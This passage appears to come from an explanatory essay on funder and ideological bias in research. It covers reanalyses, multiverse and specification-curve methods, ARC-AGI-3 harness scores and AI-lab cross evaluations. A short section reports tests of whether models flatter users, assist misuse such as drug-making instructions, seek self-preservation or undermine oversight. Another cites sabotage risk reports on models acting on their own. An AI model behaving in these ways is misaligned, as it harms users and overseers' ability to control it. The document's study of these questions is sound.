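Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but concluded that they were an artefact of three modelling decisions. The most important of these concerns the academic disciplines. With no controls and each team weighted equally, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams is 0.05 (standard error 0.03), which is not statistically significant. Adding only the controls for discipline doubles the gap to 0.10. The other controls have little effect.

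An effect that appears only after adjustment can be real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pro-immigration teams' estimates are 0.06 higher than anti-immigration teams' within each discipline, and that economists' usual methods give estimates 0.06 lower than sociologists'. If three-quarters of the pro-immigration teams are economists and three-quarters of the anti-immigration teams are sociologists, the raw gap is only 0.03, and adjusting for discipline recovers the 0.06.

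Statisticians call this pattern suppression. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post, reproduces Auspurg and Brüderl's warning that suppression is rare and often signals a badly specified model unless there is a theory behind it. Borjas and Breznau justified including discipline by arguing that researchers in different fields learn different methods and that their training may also affect their politics, but they did not explain why discipline should hide the effect of opinion. Their own argument against the 2022 analysis also raises some trouble for controlling for discipline. If people choose a field partly because of their politics, discipline is one of the routes by which opinion affects results, and controlling for it blocks that route.

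Borjas and Breznau coded the disciplines in a way that left four teams, with 80 estimates between them, each alone in its category. A regression that controls for discipline estimates the effect of opinion from differences between teams in the same category, so these four teams contributed nothing to the estimate. Auspurg and Brüderl say that the four teams' results contradicted the hypothesis. When they recoded the disciplines so that the four teams counted, the effect was no longer significant. They also objected that Borjas and Breznau had built the outcome variable and weighted the models differently from the 2022 paper. When they used the 2022 methods instead, they again could not distinguish the effect from zero.

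Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the comment contained no new evidence that warranted a correction, and that the claim of a coding error was "simply false". Part of the dispute is over the word "excluded". Nobody deleted the 80 estimates, and the regressions in the supplement list all 1,253 observations. Auspurg and Brüderl wrote in the preprint of *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* that the four teams' data "were excluded", and later that they were "effectively excluded", which is more accurate. A coding scheme that isolates four teams isn't an error if a researcher chose it deliberately. But the estimate still ignores those teams, and a result that depends on ignoring four of 71 teams is weak.

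### Two sets of models

Both sides ran many alternative models and reached opposite conclusions. Borjas and Breznau ran 883, and analysts' opinions had a significant effect in 88.2% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84, and the effect was indistinguishable from zero in 81. The three exceptions were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants of it.

The two sets differ because each pair varied different things. Borjas and Breznau varied the measure of opinion, the outcome, the controls and the weights, and they coded discipline in three ways. Coding only the lead author's discipline gave a gap of 0.068. Using a separate category for each of the 28 combinations of disciplines within teams gave 0.080. With only 71 teams, that coding probably isolates even more of them, so it does little to answer the objection. Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines in other ways, gave more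 weight to precise estimates, and ran some models on team averages instead of individual estimates.

In an interview published before the comment appeared, Breznau told Dolan that he and Borjas had "modeled nearly every possible alternative model specification". The comment shows that they had left out some reasonable specifications. The 883 models also all reuse the same 71 teams, so they don't amount to 883 pieces of evidence. The same is true of Auspurg and Brüderl's 81 null results.

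In *The new rule in economics* (2026), Gelman made fun of the thresholds. Researchers usually star a result when its P value is below 0.05. Borjas and Breznau starred anything below 0.10, the threshold behind their count of 88.2%, and in a table in their reply they raised the cut-off to 0.20. Gelman thinks researchers should not use such thresholds, and he notes that even an estimate one standard error from zero is some evidence about the direction of an effect, provided it was not selected. Auspurg and Brüderl's objection amounts to saying that the estimate was selected, intentionally or not.

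### What is left of the finding

The gap of 0.085 should not be quoted as the size of an ideological lean, and the unadjusted gap of 0.05 is safer. The unadjusted gap has a standard error of 0.03, so its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.01 to 0.11. The data are therefore compatible with no lean and also with one as large as Borjas and Breznau reported. Auspurg and Brüderl have shown that the evidence for a lean is fragile, but not that there is no lean, which an experiment with nine anti-immigration teams could hardly have shown.

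One comparison in the supplement shows a difference without controls for discipline. Borjas and Breznau compared the 31 pro-immigration teams with the other 40, which avoids relying on the nine anti-immigration teams. With no controls, the pro-immigration teams' average estimate was 0.03 higher (standard error 0.02), which is not significant. But their estimates were 12 percentage points less likely to be large, negative and significant (standard error 4 points). The two groups did not differ in how often their estimates were large, positive and significant. If opinion did affect the pro-immigration teams, it may have led them to avoid unwelcome results rather than produce welcome ones.

 

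That result is only a lead to follow up, because it concerns one of several outcomes that Borjas and Breznau examined, they did not plan the test before seeing the data, and it depends on how the outcome variable was constructed, which Auspurg and Brüderl dispute. Still, it suggests a pattern to look for in studies of AI risk, in which one group of analysts rarely reports a large uplift but otherwise resembles the other group. Comparing the groups' averages would mostly miss this pattern.

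The experiment could have missed a link between analysts' views and their results for three reasons. All the teams began by reproducing a null result, and Borjas and Breznau suspect that this drew the teams' later estimates towards zero. The analysis also covers every model that the teams submitted, with a median of 12 per team, so it cannot show whether a team's views would have affected which model it chose as its headline result. Finally, the researchers knew that the organisers would see their answers about immigration, and some who favoured tougher laws may have given a more moderate answer. This problem would not arise in a study of analysts' funding.

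### Which result a pro-immigration researcher would want

Borjas and Breznau treat an increase in support for social programmes as the pro-immigration result, on the grounds that social scientists take such support as a sign of social cohesion. A reader commenting under the blog post objected that his libertarian friends favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for the welfare state, while many left-of-centre academics hope for the opposite. To tell which result suits a researcher, we therefore also need to know what that researcher thinks of welfare.

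Most of the participants were sociologists (55%) or political scientists (27%), so the coding probably fits the majority. If it is wrong for some of them, the measured lean will be too small. For example, if every pro-immigration team leans by 0.04 towards the answer it would like, but a quarter of those teams would like immigration to weaken the welfare state, the group's average lean is only 0.02. The anti-immigration side has the same problem. If immigration erodes support for welfare, someone who values the welfare state has a reason to want tougher laws, but someone who dislikes it might welcome the erosion.

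The opinion question is also ambiguous, because it was about the laws in each researcher's country of residence. Two people who want identical laws would answer differently if one lived under strict laws and the other under lenient ones.

A question about AI policy could go wrong in the same way. Analysts who favour tougher AI regulation may hope to find a large uplift because it would strengthen their case, or a small one because they worry about weapons and would be relieved. The organisers could ask each analyst beforehand which result he or she would welcome, rather than infer it from a general opinion.

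### Expecting a result and wanting it

Researchers in the immigration experiment also said what they expected to find. About 55% thought that immigration somewhat reduces support for social policies, and 37% thought that it has no effect. These expectations were almost uncorrelated with opinions about immigration law (−0.08), and they did not predict the estimates. Teams that expected a negative effect were, if anything, slightly less likely to report a large negative estimate.

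In the red-card study, Silberzahn and colleagues asked their analysts how likely it was that referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. These prior beliefs also did not readily explain the differences in results. Neither experiment is a strong test, because there were only 29 red-card teams, and more than nine in ten of the immigration researchers gave one of two neighbouring answers, which leaves little variation in their views. Still, neither supports the common assumption that analysts find what they expect.

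Money seems more likely to affect what analysts want than what they expect. A grant provides no information about how dangerous a model is, but it may give analysts a reason to prefer one answer. If so, the null results on expectations do little to rule out bias from funding, and the disputed result on opinions is more relevant. Expectations and preferences may be hard to separate in research on AI risk, because people who expect great danger usually also want stricter rules.

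Evidence that researchers' views affect how they judge other people's work is older and in one respect better, because the experimenters assigned the conclusions at random. Borjas and Breznau describe an experiment from 1975 in which psychologists reviewed one of two manuscripts about student activists who had occupied a college building. The manuscripts differed only in whether the activists had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript significantly better when the activists had higher well-being. In a similar experiment in 2022, Norwegian researchers reviewed a fictitious study on relations between majority and minority groups, and rated the same design more highly when the study's conclusion suited the liberal left.

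The reviewers in the immigration experiment could not have behaved like this, because they never saw the results. Analysts see the result of each model they run before deciding whether to keep it, so they are judging a method whose conclusion they already know, as the psychologists were in 1975.

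## Reanalyses by bodies with different funders

An analyst's funder is usually on record, whereas researchers need a survey to find out what analysts think. When a regulation or a product becomes controversial, the two sides sometimes let someone else examine the evidence, and readers can then compare the new answer with the old one. Two such reanalyses, one of air pollution and one of a product for spinal surgery, were careful about who paid and who did the work. Comparisons in AI are looser because in most of them each side ran new tests instead of analysing the same data. The refitting of METR's time-horizon data is an exception.

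### The air-pollution reanalysis

In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set new limits on fine particles in the air, based partly on two studies that linked these particles to deaths. The Harvard Six Cities Study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years, and the American Cancer Society (ACS) had followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities from 1982 to 1989. In the first study the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, and in the second it was 17% higher. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists pressed for the raw data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so Harvard and the ACS asked the Health Effects Institute, a research body that studies vehicle emissions, to organise an independent reanalysis.

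The Health Effects Institute typically gets half its money from the EPA, which had set the air pollution limits, and half from 28 companies that make or sell motor vehicles and engines, which had reason to want the limits loosened. According to its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), a panel of nine scientists invited applications to do the reanalysis, and 13 teams responded. The panel judged the teams' experience and independence, then checked for conflicts of interest, such as research meant to advance a position on the limits, close work with the original researchers, or a role in writing the EPA's review of the evidence. It picked a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team received the participants' original records under a confidentiality agreement, and the original researchers could comment on the work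 but took no part in it.

Krewski's team first recomputed the published relative risks, which are the death rate in the most polluted city divided by the rate in the least polluted. They got 1.28 for the Six Cities data (originally 1.26) and 1.18 for the ACS data (originally 1.17). An audit found that the original researchers had mistakenly left out some participants, but restoring them made no material difference.

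The team then ran something like an informal multiverse analysis. Adjusting for many more personal characteristics, such as marital status and alcohol consumption, hardly changed the results, but adjusting for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant from burning fuel, changed them a good deal. The table shows the relative risk from fine particles in the ACS data, with 95% intervals.

| Statistical model | Fine particles alone | With sulphur dioxide added |
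|---|---|---|
| Treats all participants as independent | 1.18 (1.03–1.35) | 1.03 (0.95–1.13) |
| Lets death rates vary from city to city | 1.29 (1.12–1.48) | 1.14 (0.98–1.32) |
| Also adjusts for region of the country | 1.16 (0.99–1.37) | 1.11 (0.93–1.33) |

An opponent of the limits could have quoted 1.03 and a supporter 1.29, both from the same team and the same study. Which figure is fairer depends on the effect being estimated. Adjusting for sulphur dioxide is probably right for estimating the effect of fine particles alone, but it hides some of the effect of dirty air as a whole, because sulphur dioxide is part of the mixture. Missing data also weaken the adjustment, because only 38 of the 50 cities with particle data had sulphur dioxide data, and the team warned that its estimates were somewhat sensitive to which cities it included.

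The institute concluded that the reanalysis had not substantively changed the original findings, although it thought that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the deaths. So a body that got half its money from the vehicle industry confirmed a result that the industry had good reason to dislike. But this is weak evidence that funding doesn't matter, because the panel had screened out the applicants whose analyses might have favored a funder. That was sensible if the aim was an answer both sides would accept, but it means we can't tell from this case how far an analyst with a stake in the limits would have departed from Krewski's figures.

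### Medtronic's bone-growth product

Medtronic, a medical device maker, sells rhBMP-2, a bioengineered protein that surgeons use to fuse vertebrae. By 2011, more than 100,000 patients a year were receiving it in the United States. That year, the editors of a spine journal published a critical review. According to Stanford Medicine (2011), the review found that early studies by surgeons with significant financial ties to Medtronic had never reported complications, some of them catastrophic, that later came to light.

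Medtronic responded by giving Yale University all its clinical data on the product and, according to Yale Alumni Magazine, $2.5 million. Yale used the money to set up the Yale Open Data Access project and advertised for analysts. It hired two groups that specialise in reviewing medical evidence, one at the University of York in England and one at Oregon Health & Science University. Both received the same research aims and the individual records of 2,091 patients from 17 trials. The groups had no contact with each other or with Medtronic and sent any questions through a coordinator at Yale, though a Medtronic representative helped to review their drafts.

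The York team published its results as *Safety and Effectiveness of Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein-2 for Spinal Fusion* (Simmonds, Brown and colleagues, 2013). The Oregon team (Fu and colleagues) published in the same journal on the same day. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials of recombinant human bone* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) later compared the two reviews. In the table, a figure above 1 means the outcome was more common with Medtronic's product than in the comparison group.

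| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion | 1.14 (1.03–1.25) | 1.05 (0.88–1.24) for surgery from the front; 1.16 (0.96–1.41) for surgery from the back |
| Cancer by 24 months | not reported | 3.45 (1.98–6.00) |
| Cancer by 48 months | 1.98 (0.86–4.54) | 1.82 (0.84–3.95) |

York concluded that the product increased fusion rates, and Oregon that it had no proven advantage over a bone graft. Their estimates of fusion were similar, with York's figure lying between Oregon's two. The conclusions differed because York pooled all types of operation, while Oregon analysed each type separately, a defensible choice since surgeons regard them as different procedures. Splitting the patients widened the intervals, and neither of Oregon's results was statistically significant.

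The cancer results depended on the date chosen. At 24 months, Oregon reported a risk more than three times as high, while York gave no figure. At 48 months, both found roughly double the risk, which could have been due to chance. There were few cases, of many different cancers, and Oregon urged caution. Still, a journalist who had only the Oregon paper could have written a far more alarming story than one who had only the York paper.

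Medtronic's money paid for both teams, so a difference in funding can't explain the gap between their results. A comparison between funders would have to separate any effect of funding from gaps like this one. Low and colleagues state that neither the teams nor the funders had any financial interest in the product. That is true of Yale, but the money had come from Medtronic, and if it had biased both teams equally in the product's favour, comparing them would not reveal it. Neither team's conclusions were especially favourable, though. York judged the reduction in pain too small to matter to patients, and Oregon said it was hard to identify clear reasons to use the product at all.

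In *Reporting of industry funded study outcome data*, Rodgers, Brown and colleagues in the York group checked the patient records against Medtronic's internal reports and the published company-funded articles. According to the University of York (2013), the articles reported adverse events so sparsely and inconsistently that nobody could have judged the product's safety from them. The missing data had not substantially changed the results on effectiveness. Oregon's researchers concluded that the articles had exaggerated the benefits as well as played down the harms. The two teams may have disagreed about the benefits because York, like the company's authors, found an increase in fusion and Oregon did not.

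The teams agreed on harms, and they traced the fault to results missing from the early articles rather than to statistical models. Because the articles shared this error, a many-analysts study of the published data could not have detected it. The full records were also flawed, since the Oregon team noted that the people running the trials had recorded harms poorly.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

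ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published two sets of scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Each set used a different harness, the software that connects the model to a game and determines what it can remember between moves. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort that a user can select.

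| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize ran the tests for both columns itself, so a difference in testers does not explain the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. But OpenAI had argued for the second setup. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI objected that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once a game grew long. With both settings changed, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

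OpenAI defends its settings because they match the way its products work. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because identical conditions allow a fair comparison between companies, and because it thinks a truly general AI should manage under them. The two sides have different estimands, and each side's settings suit its own. OpenAI's estimand is often the better one for a question about risk, because someone trying to misuse a model would use the best setup available. OpenAI's settings also produce the more impressive result. Its choice fits the suspicion that companies lean towards alarm when they measure capabilities, but a disinterested analyst could have made the same choice.

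The higher figure spread further than the details behind it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a popular comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, used the Provider Adapter for Astra and the Standard harness for Sol. The outlet admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

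None of these scores is a reanalysis, because a model that plays the games again produces new data. But the two organisations used records of human players differently. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, and it bases the human standard for each level on the players who completed it. OpenAI estimated from the official logs of play that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true, because every game can be solvable even if many players give up or play inefficiently. But Sol's 38.3% looks close to human when compared with 48% and poor when compared with 100%. The choice is similar to the one about drop-outs in the invented uplift trial, because counting only the people who finished sets a demanding standard. Here, too, the company's figure made its model look more capable.

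### Rival companies testing each other's models

In early summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and they published their findings on the same day in August. Each company paid its own staff and picked its own tests. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) examined whether OpenAI's models would flatter users, help with misuse, try to preserve themselves or undermine human oversight. They used simulated situations and switched off some of the models' usual external safeguards. OpenAI (2025) reported its tests of Anthropic's models and described the exchange as the first of its kind.

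Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that no model seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including requests for detailed instructions on making drugs. A company might want to embarrass a rival, but Anthropic and OpenAI each had a reason for restraint because they knew the other was about to publish too. The findings don't show which incentive was stronger, or whether either had any effect.

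The different tests are a bigger obstacle. A company has probably used its own tests while developing its models, so its models may do better on them even if its staff score everything fairly. Suppose two companies each test both companies' models and report how often each model complies with harmful requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's test | 8% | 12% |
| Company B's test | 11% | 9% |

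Model A looks 4 points safer than model B on company A's test, and model B looks 2 points safer than model A on company B's. Adding the two gaps cancels the strictness of each test and the true difference between the models, leaving 6 points, or an average home advantage of 3 points per company. This is a better measure than either company's results alone, but it still combines bias in the scoring with the effects of training and of choosing convenient scenarios. To separate them, the companies could swap transcripts of the models' answers and each score the same set without knowing which model wrote which answer.

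### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also writes reports on the risks its own models might pose, and has let METR examine several of them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. METR received redacted and unredacted drafts and other materials, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

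METR did the same in early 2026 for a report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that Anthropic had on the whole represented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve the report in places. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development.

METR has no product to sell, so it differs from Anthropic in the way a study of funding effects requires. But Anthropic decided what to share, and METR could not have seen the unredacted material without Anthropic's cooperation. A reviewer that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, although METR also has a reputation for independence to protect. Outsiders cannot check how much these incentives affected the review, because the public sees only the redacted reports.

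METR also started from Anthropic's argument and judged whether it held up, rather than drawing its own conclusion from the data. The original articles may have similarly influenced the reanalysts in the hundred-study project. A conclusion in words also hides a good deal of disagreement. Two people could both sign a statement that a risk is "very low" when one means one in a thousand and the other means one in a hundred thousand.

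The reviews also changed the report itself. METR assessed the Opus 4.6 report as it stood on 11 February and again on 3 March, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to bring the public version into line with the second. This may improve the report, but it makes a lean harder to measure, because the company's final text may already reflect the reviewer's objections. The best comparison would be between the company's first draft and an outside estimate made before the two had talked. METR's two reviews, with an appendix on how they differ, preserve part of that history.

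### One team on each side

Even a perfect version of these exchanges would have too few analysts. With one team on each side and the 2.5 points of noise assumed earlier, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so a company team and a philanthropy team could easily differ by 4 points with neither team leaning. Estimating the noise would take at least two teams with the same funder. The York and Oregon teams in the Medtronic project give a rough idea of it, but that project had no second funder to compare.

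One could combine many small cases by counting how often the industry-funded side gave the more favourable answer. If funding made no difference, this would happen about half the time, and the chance of it happening in five cases out of five would be only 1 in 32, or about 3%. The calculation assumes that the cases were collected without regard to their results, which is not true of famous cases. Harvard, the ACS and Medtronic all opened their data after a public dispute, and journalists have more reason to write about Astra's two scores than about a test on which a company and an outsider agreed.

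## How a multiverse analysis is built and tested

A researcher who can't recruit more teams can instead run the analyses that other teams might reasonably have chosen and see where the published figure falls among the results. Deciding which analyses to include is the hard part, and that choice can itself be biased.

### From extreme bounds to specification curves

In 1983 the economist Edward Leamer objected that a published result may depend on an arbitrary choice by a researcher who wants a publishable story. His remedy, extreme bounds analysis, was to run a regression with every possible combination of control variables. According to *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015), he counted a relationship as robust only if it was statistically significant in every regression. A relationship can fail that standard because of one odd combination among thousands, and in 1997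 Xavier Sala-i-Martin proposed using a weighted average of the test statistics instead.

In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) examined the choices researchers make before fitting any model, such as whom to exclude and how to code the answers. Each set of choices turns the same raw data into a different dataset, and they called the collection of datasets a multiverse. One of their examples was a finding that women's religiosity depends on a combination of their fertility and whether they are single. Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues give the P value for that one analysis as 0.012 in slides for a 2019 talk, a result most journals would accept. Steegen and colleagues used the example to show that analysing a single dataset can mislead.

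Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson varied the data processing and the statistical model together, and added a graph and a significance test for the whole set of specifications. They include a specification if it fits the theory, they expect it to be statistically valid, and it does not merely duplicate another. They published the final version as *Specification curve analysis* (2020).

### Eight analyses of one trial

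The invented uplift trial from the first section can serve as an example. Each group had 400 people, and 100 dropped out of the AI group, compared with 40 from the internet group.

The analyst first lists the decisions that turn the raw records into the published number. A real trial would have dozens, but this example uses three: what counts as success, how to treat drop-outs, and which statistical test to use. The analyst then lists the defensible options for each. Success could mean finishing the whole procedure, as 120 people in the AI group and 108 in the internet group did, or getting through the hardest step. Suppose 204 of the 300 people who stayed in the AI group got through that step, as did 180 of the 360 who stayed in the internet group. The analyst can count drop-outs as failures or leave them out. The test can be two-sided, which checks for a difference in either direction,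 or one-sided, which checks only for an increase.

The analyst then removes combinations that make no sense. For example, if success meant the number of weeks someone took to finish, the analyst could not count drop-outs as failures, because they have no finishing time. Here all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations make sense, so the analyst runs them all and sorts the results by size. In the table, a result counts as alarming if the uplift is at least 5 points and the P value is below 0.05. The analyst should fix this rule beforehand.

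| Uplift (points) | Success | Drop-outs | Test | P value | Alarming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (published) | Whole procedure | Failures | Two-sided | 0.35 | No |
| 3 | Whole procedure | Failures | One-sided | 0.17 | No |
| 6 | Hardest step | Failures | Two-sided | 0.09 | No |
| 6 | Hardest step | Failures | One-sided | 0.045 | Yes |
| 10 | Whole procedure | Left out | Two-sided | 0.007 | Yes |
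| 10 | Whole procedure | Left out | One-sided | 0.004 | Yes |
| 18 | Hardest step | Left out | Two-sided | Below 0.001 | Yes |
| 18 | Hardest step | Left out | One-sided | Below 0.001 | Yes |

The median uplift is 8 points, and five of the eight results are alarming. The published result has the smallest uplift and the highest P value.

To find which decision matters most, the analyst changes each one while holding the others fixed. Leaving out the drop-outs raises the uplift from 3 to 10 points under one definition of success and from 6 to 18 under the other, an average increase of 9.5 points. Changing the definition of success adds 5.5 points on average. The choice of test doesn't affect the uplift, but it can change whether a 6-point uplift counts as alarming.

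A specification curve presents the same table as a graph. Each result is a dot, and the dots run from smallest to largest. A grid of marks underneath shows the choices that produced each result. When a choice affects the results, its marks bunch at one end. Here, every mark for "left out" would be on the right.

Simonsohn and colleagues first tried their method on a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. They varied five decisions, including which storms to drop as outliers and how to measure the femininity of a name, which produced 1,728 specifications. The estimates ran from one fewer death to 12 more for a hurricane with a feminine name. Nearly all of them (1,704) had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant. The journal had already published four critical letters, each with its own preferred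 analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues noted that nearly 1,700 of the specifications could have supported such a letter, while 37 could have supported a reply.

Specifications can also fail to run, especially with complex models. Linde and colleagues note that researchers often get around such failures by switching algorithms or settings and rarely say so in print. They recommend reporting the failures. Silently dropping failed specifications could distort the curve if they come mostly from one end of it.

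### The joint test

The eight results all come from the same 800 people, so even if AI access did nothing, an unlucky draw of participants could make most of the specifications significant at once. The joint test of Simonsohn and colleagues measures how often that would happen:

1. Run every specification on the real data. Record the median effect, the share of estimates with the more common sign, and the share that have that sign and are also significant.
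2. Shuffle the column that shows which group each person was in, and leave the rest of each person's record alone. Any link between group and success is now an accident.
3. Run every specification again on the shuffled data and record the same three numbers.
4. Repeat the shuffling several hundred times.
5. For each of the three numbers, find the share of shuffled datasets that gave a value at least as extreme as the real one. That share is the P value.

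For the hurricanes, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names 500 times. They also applied the test to an experiment in which researchers had sent employers fictitious CVs, some with distinctively Black names. Those researchers had concluded that applicants with such names got fewer calls back and benefited less from a better CV. The table gives the results from the 2015 version, with P values in brackets.

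| Claim | Median effect | Estimates with the same sign | Same sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricanes kill more people | 1.63 more deaths (0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (0.850) |
| Black names get fewer calls | 3.1 points fewer (below 0.002) | 90 of 90 (0.125) | 85 of 90 (below 0.002) |
| Black names gain less from a better CV | 2.0 points less (0.030) | 79 of 90 (0.13) | 13 of 90 (0.162) |

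The hurricane claim fails on all three measures. In 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the real data produced no more significant results than chance usually does. The second claim is robust and the third is doubtful. All 90 estimates for the second claim had the same sign, but the P value in the middle column is 0.125, because similar specifications tend to agree even when the labels are shuffled. In any specification curve, then, agreement on the sign may be weak evidence.

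The test also copes with specifications whose own P values are wrong. In a simulation in the supplement to the 2020 paper, Simonsohn and colleagues fitted a common model for counts to data that broke its assumptions. Each specification on its own found an effect that wasn't there more than 40% of the time, while the joint test did so about 5% of the time, as it should. (They used a related resampling method there, which also works for data without random assignment.)

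When drop-out is uneven, though, the joint test can give a low P value even if the model is useless. In the invented trial, the 140 drop-outs were split 100 to 40 between the groups, but shuffling the labels spreads them about evenly. If the weakest participants in the AI group were the ones who left, the four specifications that exclude drop-outs would still show an uplift, and the shuffled data would rarely match it. A low P value would therefore show that access to the model changed something, but that might only be who stayed in the trial.

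The developers of specr, a software package for specification curves, write in R-universe's *Inference with specification curve analysis* that they long hesitated to include the joint test because it was unclear when it is appropriate.

### One paper's position and a group's lean

The published result in the invented trial has the lowest uplift in its multiverse, so it lies at the reassuring end. Its position is the share of specifications with a smaller uplift plus half the share with the same uplift, on a scale from 0 (most reassuring) to 1 (most alarming). Of the eight specifications, none has a smaller uplift and two have the same uplift (the published one and its one-sided version), so the position is 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125. A related measure, the m-value, is the estimated share of plausible analyses that would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one.

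A paper's position on the curve shows which way its choices moved the result, but not the reason for them. Many analysts with no stake in AI would count drop-outs as failures by default. An analyst who chose a specification at random would land in the lowest eighth of the curve one time in eight.

Evidence of a lean has to come from many papers or teams. If authors chose at random, positions would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.29. The average over 20 papers would have a standard error of about 0.065, so an average of 0.35 for 20 company-funded papers would be hard to explain by chance. But authors don't choose at random. If everyone in a field counts drop-outs as failures, everyone's papers will have low positions, so the company-funded average should be compared with the average for other funders rather than with 0.5. The standard error of the difference between two groups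 of 20 papers is about 0.09, so their averages would have to differ by almost 0.2 before a reader could be fairly confident of a lean.

Having many teams analyze the same trial avoids the problem of papers that differ in their questions and data. The multiverse then provides a common scale for comparing the teams' answers.

### Whether the options are really interchangeable

All these calculations weight every specification equally. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that this makes sense only when the options are interchangeable, and often they aren't. One measure may be more accurate than another, two analyses may estimate different effects, or one analysis may use so much less data that it would miss a real effect. A researcher who includes an inferior option alongside the better one for each of five decisions gets 32 specifications, of which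 only one (3%) uses the better option throughout. With two inferior options per decision, the share falls to 0.4%.

In one simulated study of 300 people, inflammation raised depression with a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations. Mechanically combining 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers produced a multiverse of 1,216 specifications. Only 27% of the estimates were significant, and the median effect was 0.01, so anyone who trusted the median would have wrongly concluded that inflammation has no effect on depression.

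The main culprit was fatigue. In the simulated world, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, and controlling for a common effect of two things distorts the link between them. Among equally tired people, those with little inflammation must be tired for some other reason, and the reason is often depression, so inflammation appears to protect people from depression. Del Giudice and Gangestad then kept only the options they could justify in advance. That left six specifications without fatigue, all of them significant, with effects between 0.14 and 0.16. (The measures of inflammation were imperfect, so an estimate somewhat below 0.20 is what one should expect.)

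They did not claim that a real researcher would know the right causal model. If fatigue were instead a step on the way from inflammation to depression, a researcher who wanted only the direct effect would have to control for it. They ran six more specifications on that assumption and got effects between −0.04 and 0.01. For such cases, they advise reporting two small multiverses side by side and looking for evidence that would decide between the causal models. Averaging the two multiverses would give an answer that is wrong under both models.

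Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, similarly argues that the alternative regressions economists routinely add to their papers may each have their own estimand. Her proposed "robustness radius" measures how far those estimands are from that of the main analysis, after allowing for sampling error.

The invented uplift trial should be split in the same way, since its two treatments of drop-outs arguably have different estimands. The overall median uplift of 8 points does not estimate either one. The four specifications that count drop-outs as failures have a median of 4.5 points, and one of them is alarming, while the four that leave drop-outs out have a median of 14 points, and all are alarming.

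### The dispute over billions of regressions

In 2025 the disagreement about which specifications count reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, ran every combination of their chosen options on four topics. The largest analysis, on the generosity of welfare states, used 18 explanatory variables, which can be combined in 262,143 ways. They crossed these with seven groups of countries, three periods, six measures of generosity, four ways of allowing for fixed differences between countries or years, and three ways of calculating standard errors, for a total of 396,360,216 regressions. Each regression gives an estimate for every variable in it, so the four topics together produced more than 3.6 billion estimates.

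Most of the welfare-state variables were significant in only 20% to 40% of their estimates, even at a lenient threshold of 0.10, and almost all had many significant estimates in both directions. To find the source of the instability, Ganslmeier and Vlandas changed one choice at random and checked whether the estimate switched between significantly positive, significantly negative and not significant. With this method and two others, they found that the sample and the measure of the outcome mattered more than the control variables, which Leamer had focused on. The results were steadier for trust in institutions, a topic with a much larger sample.

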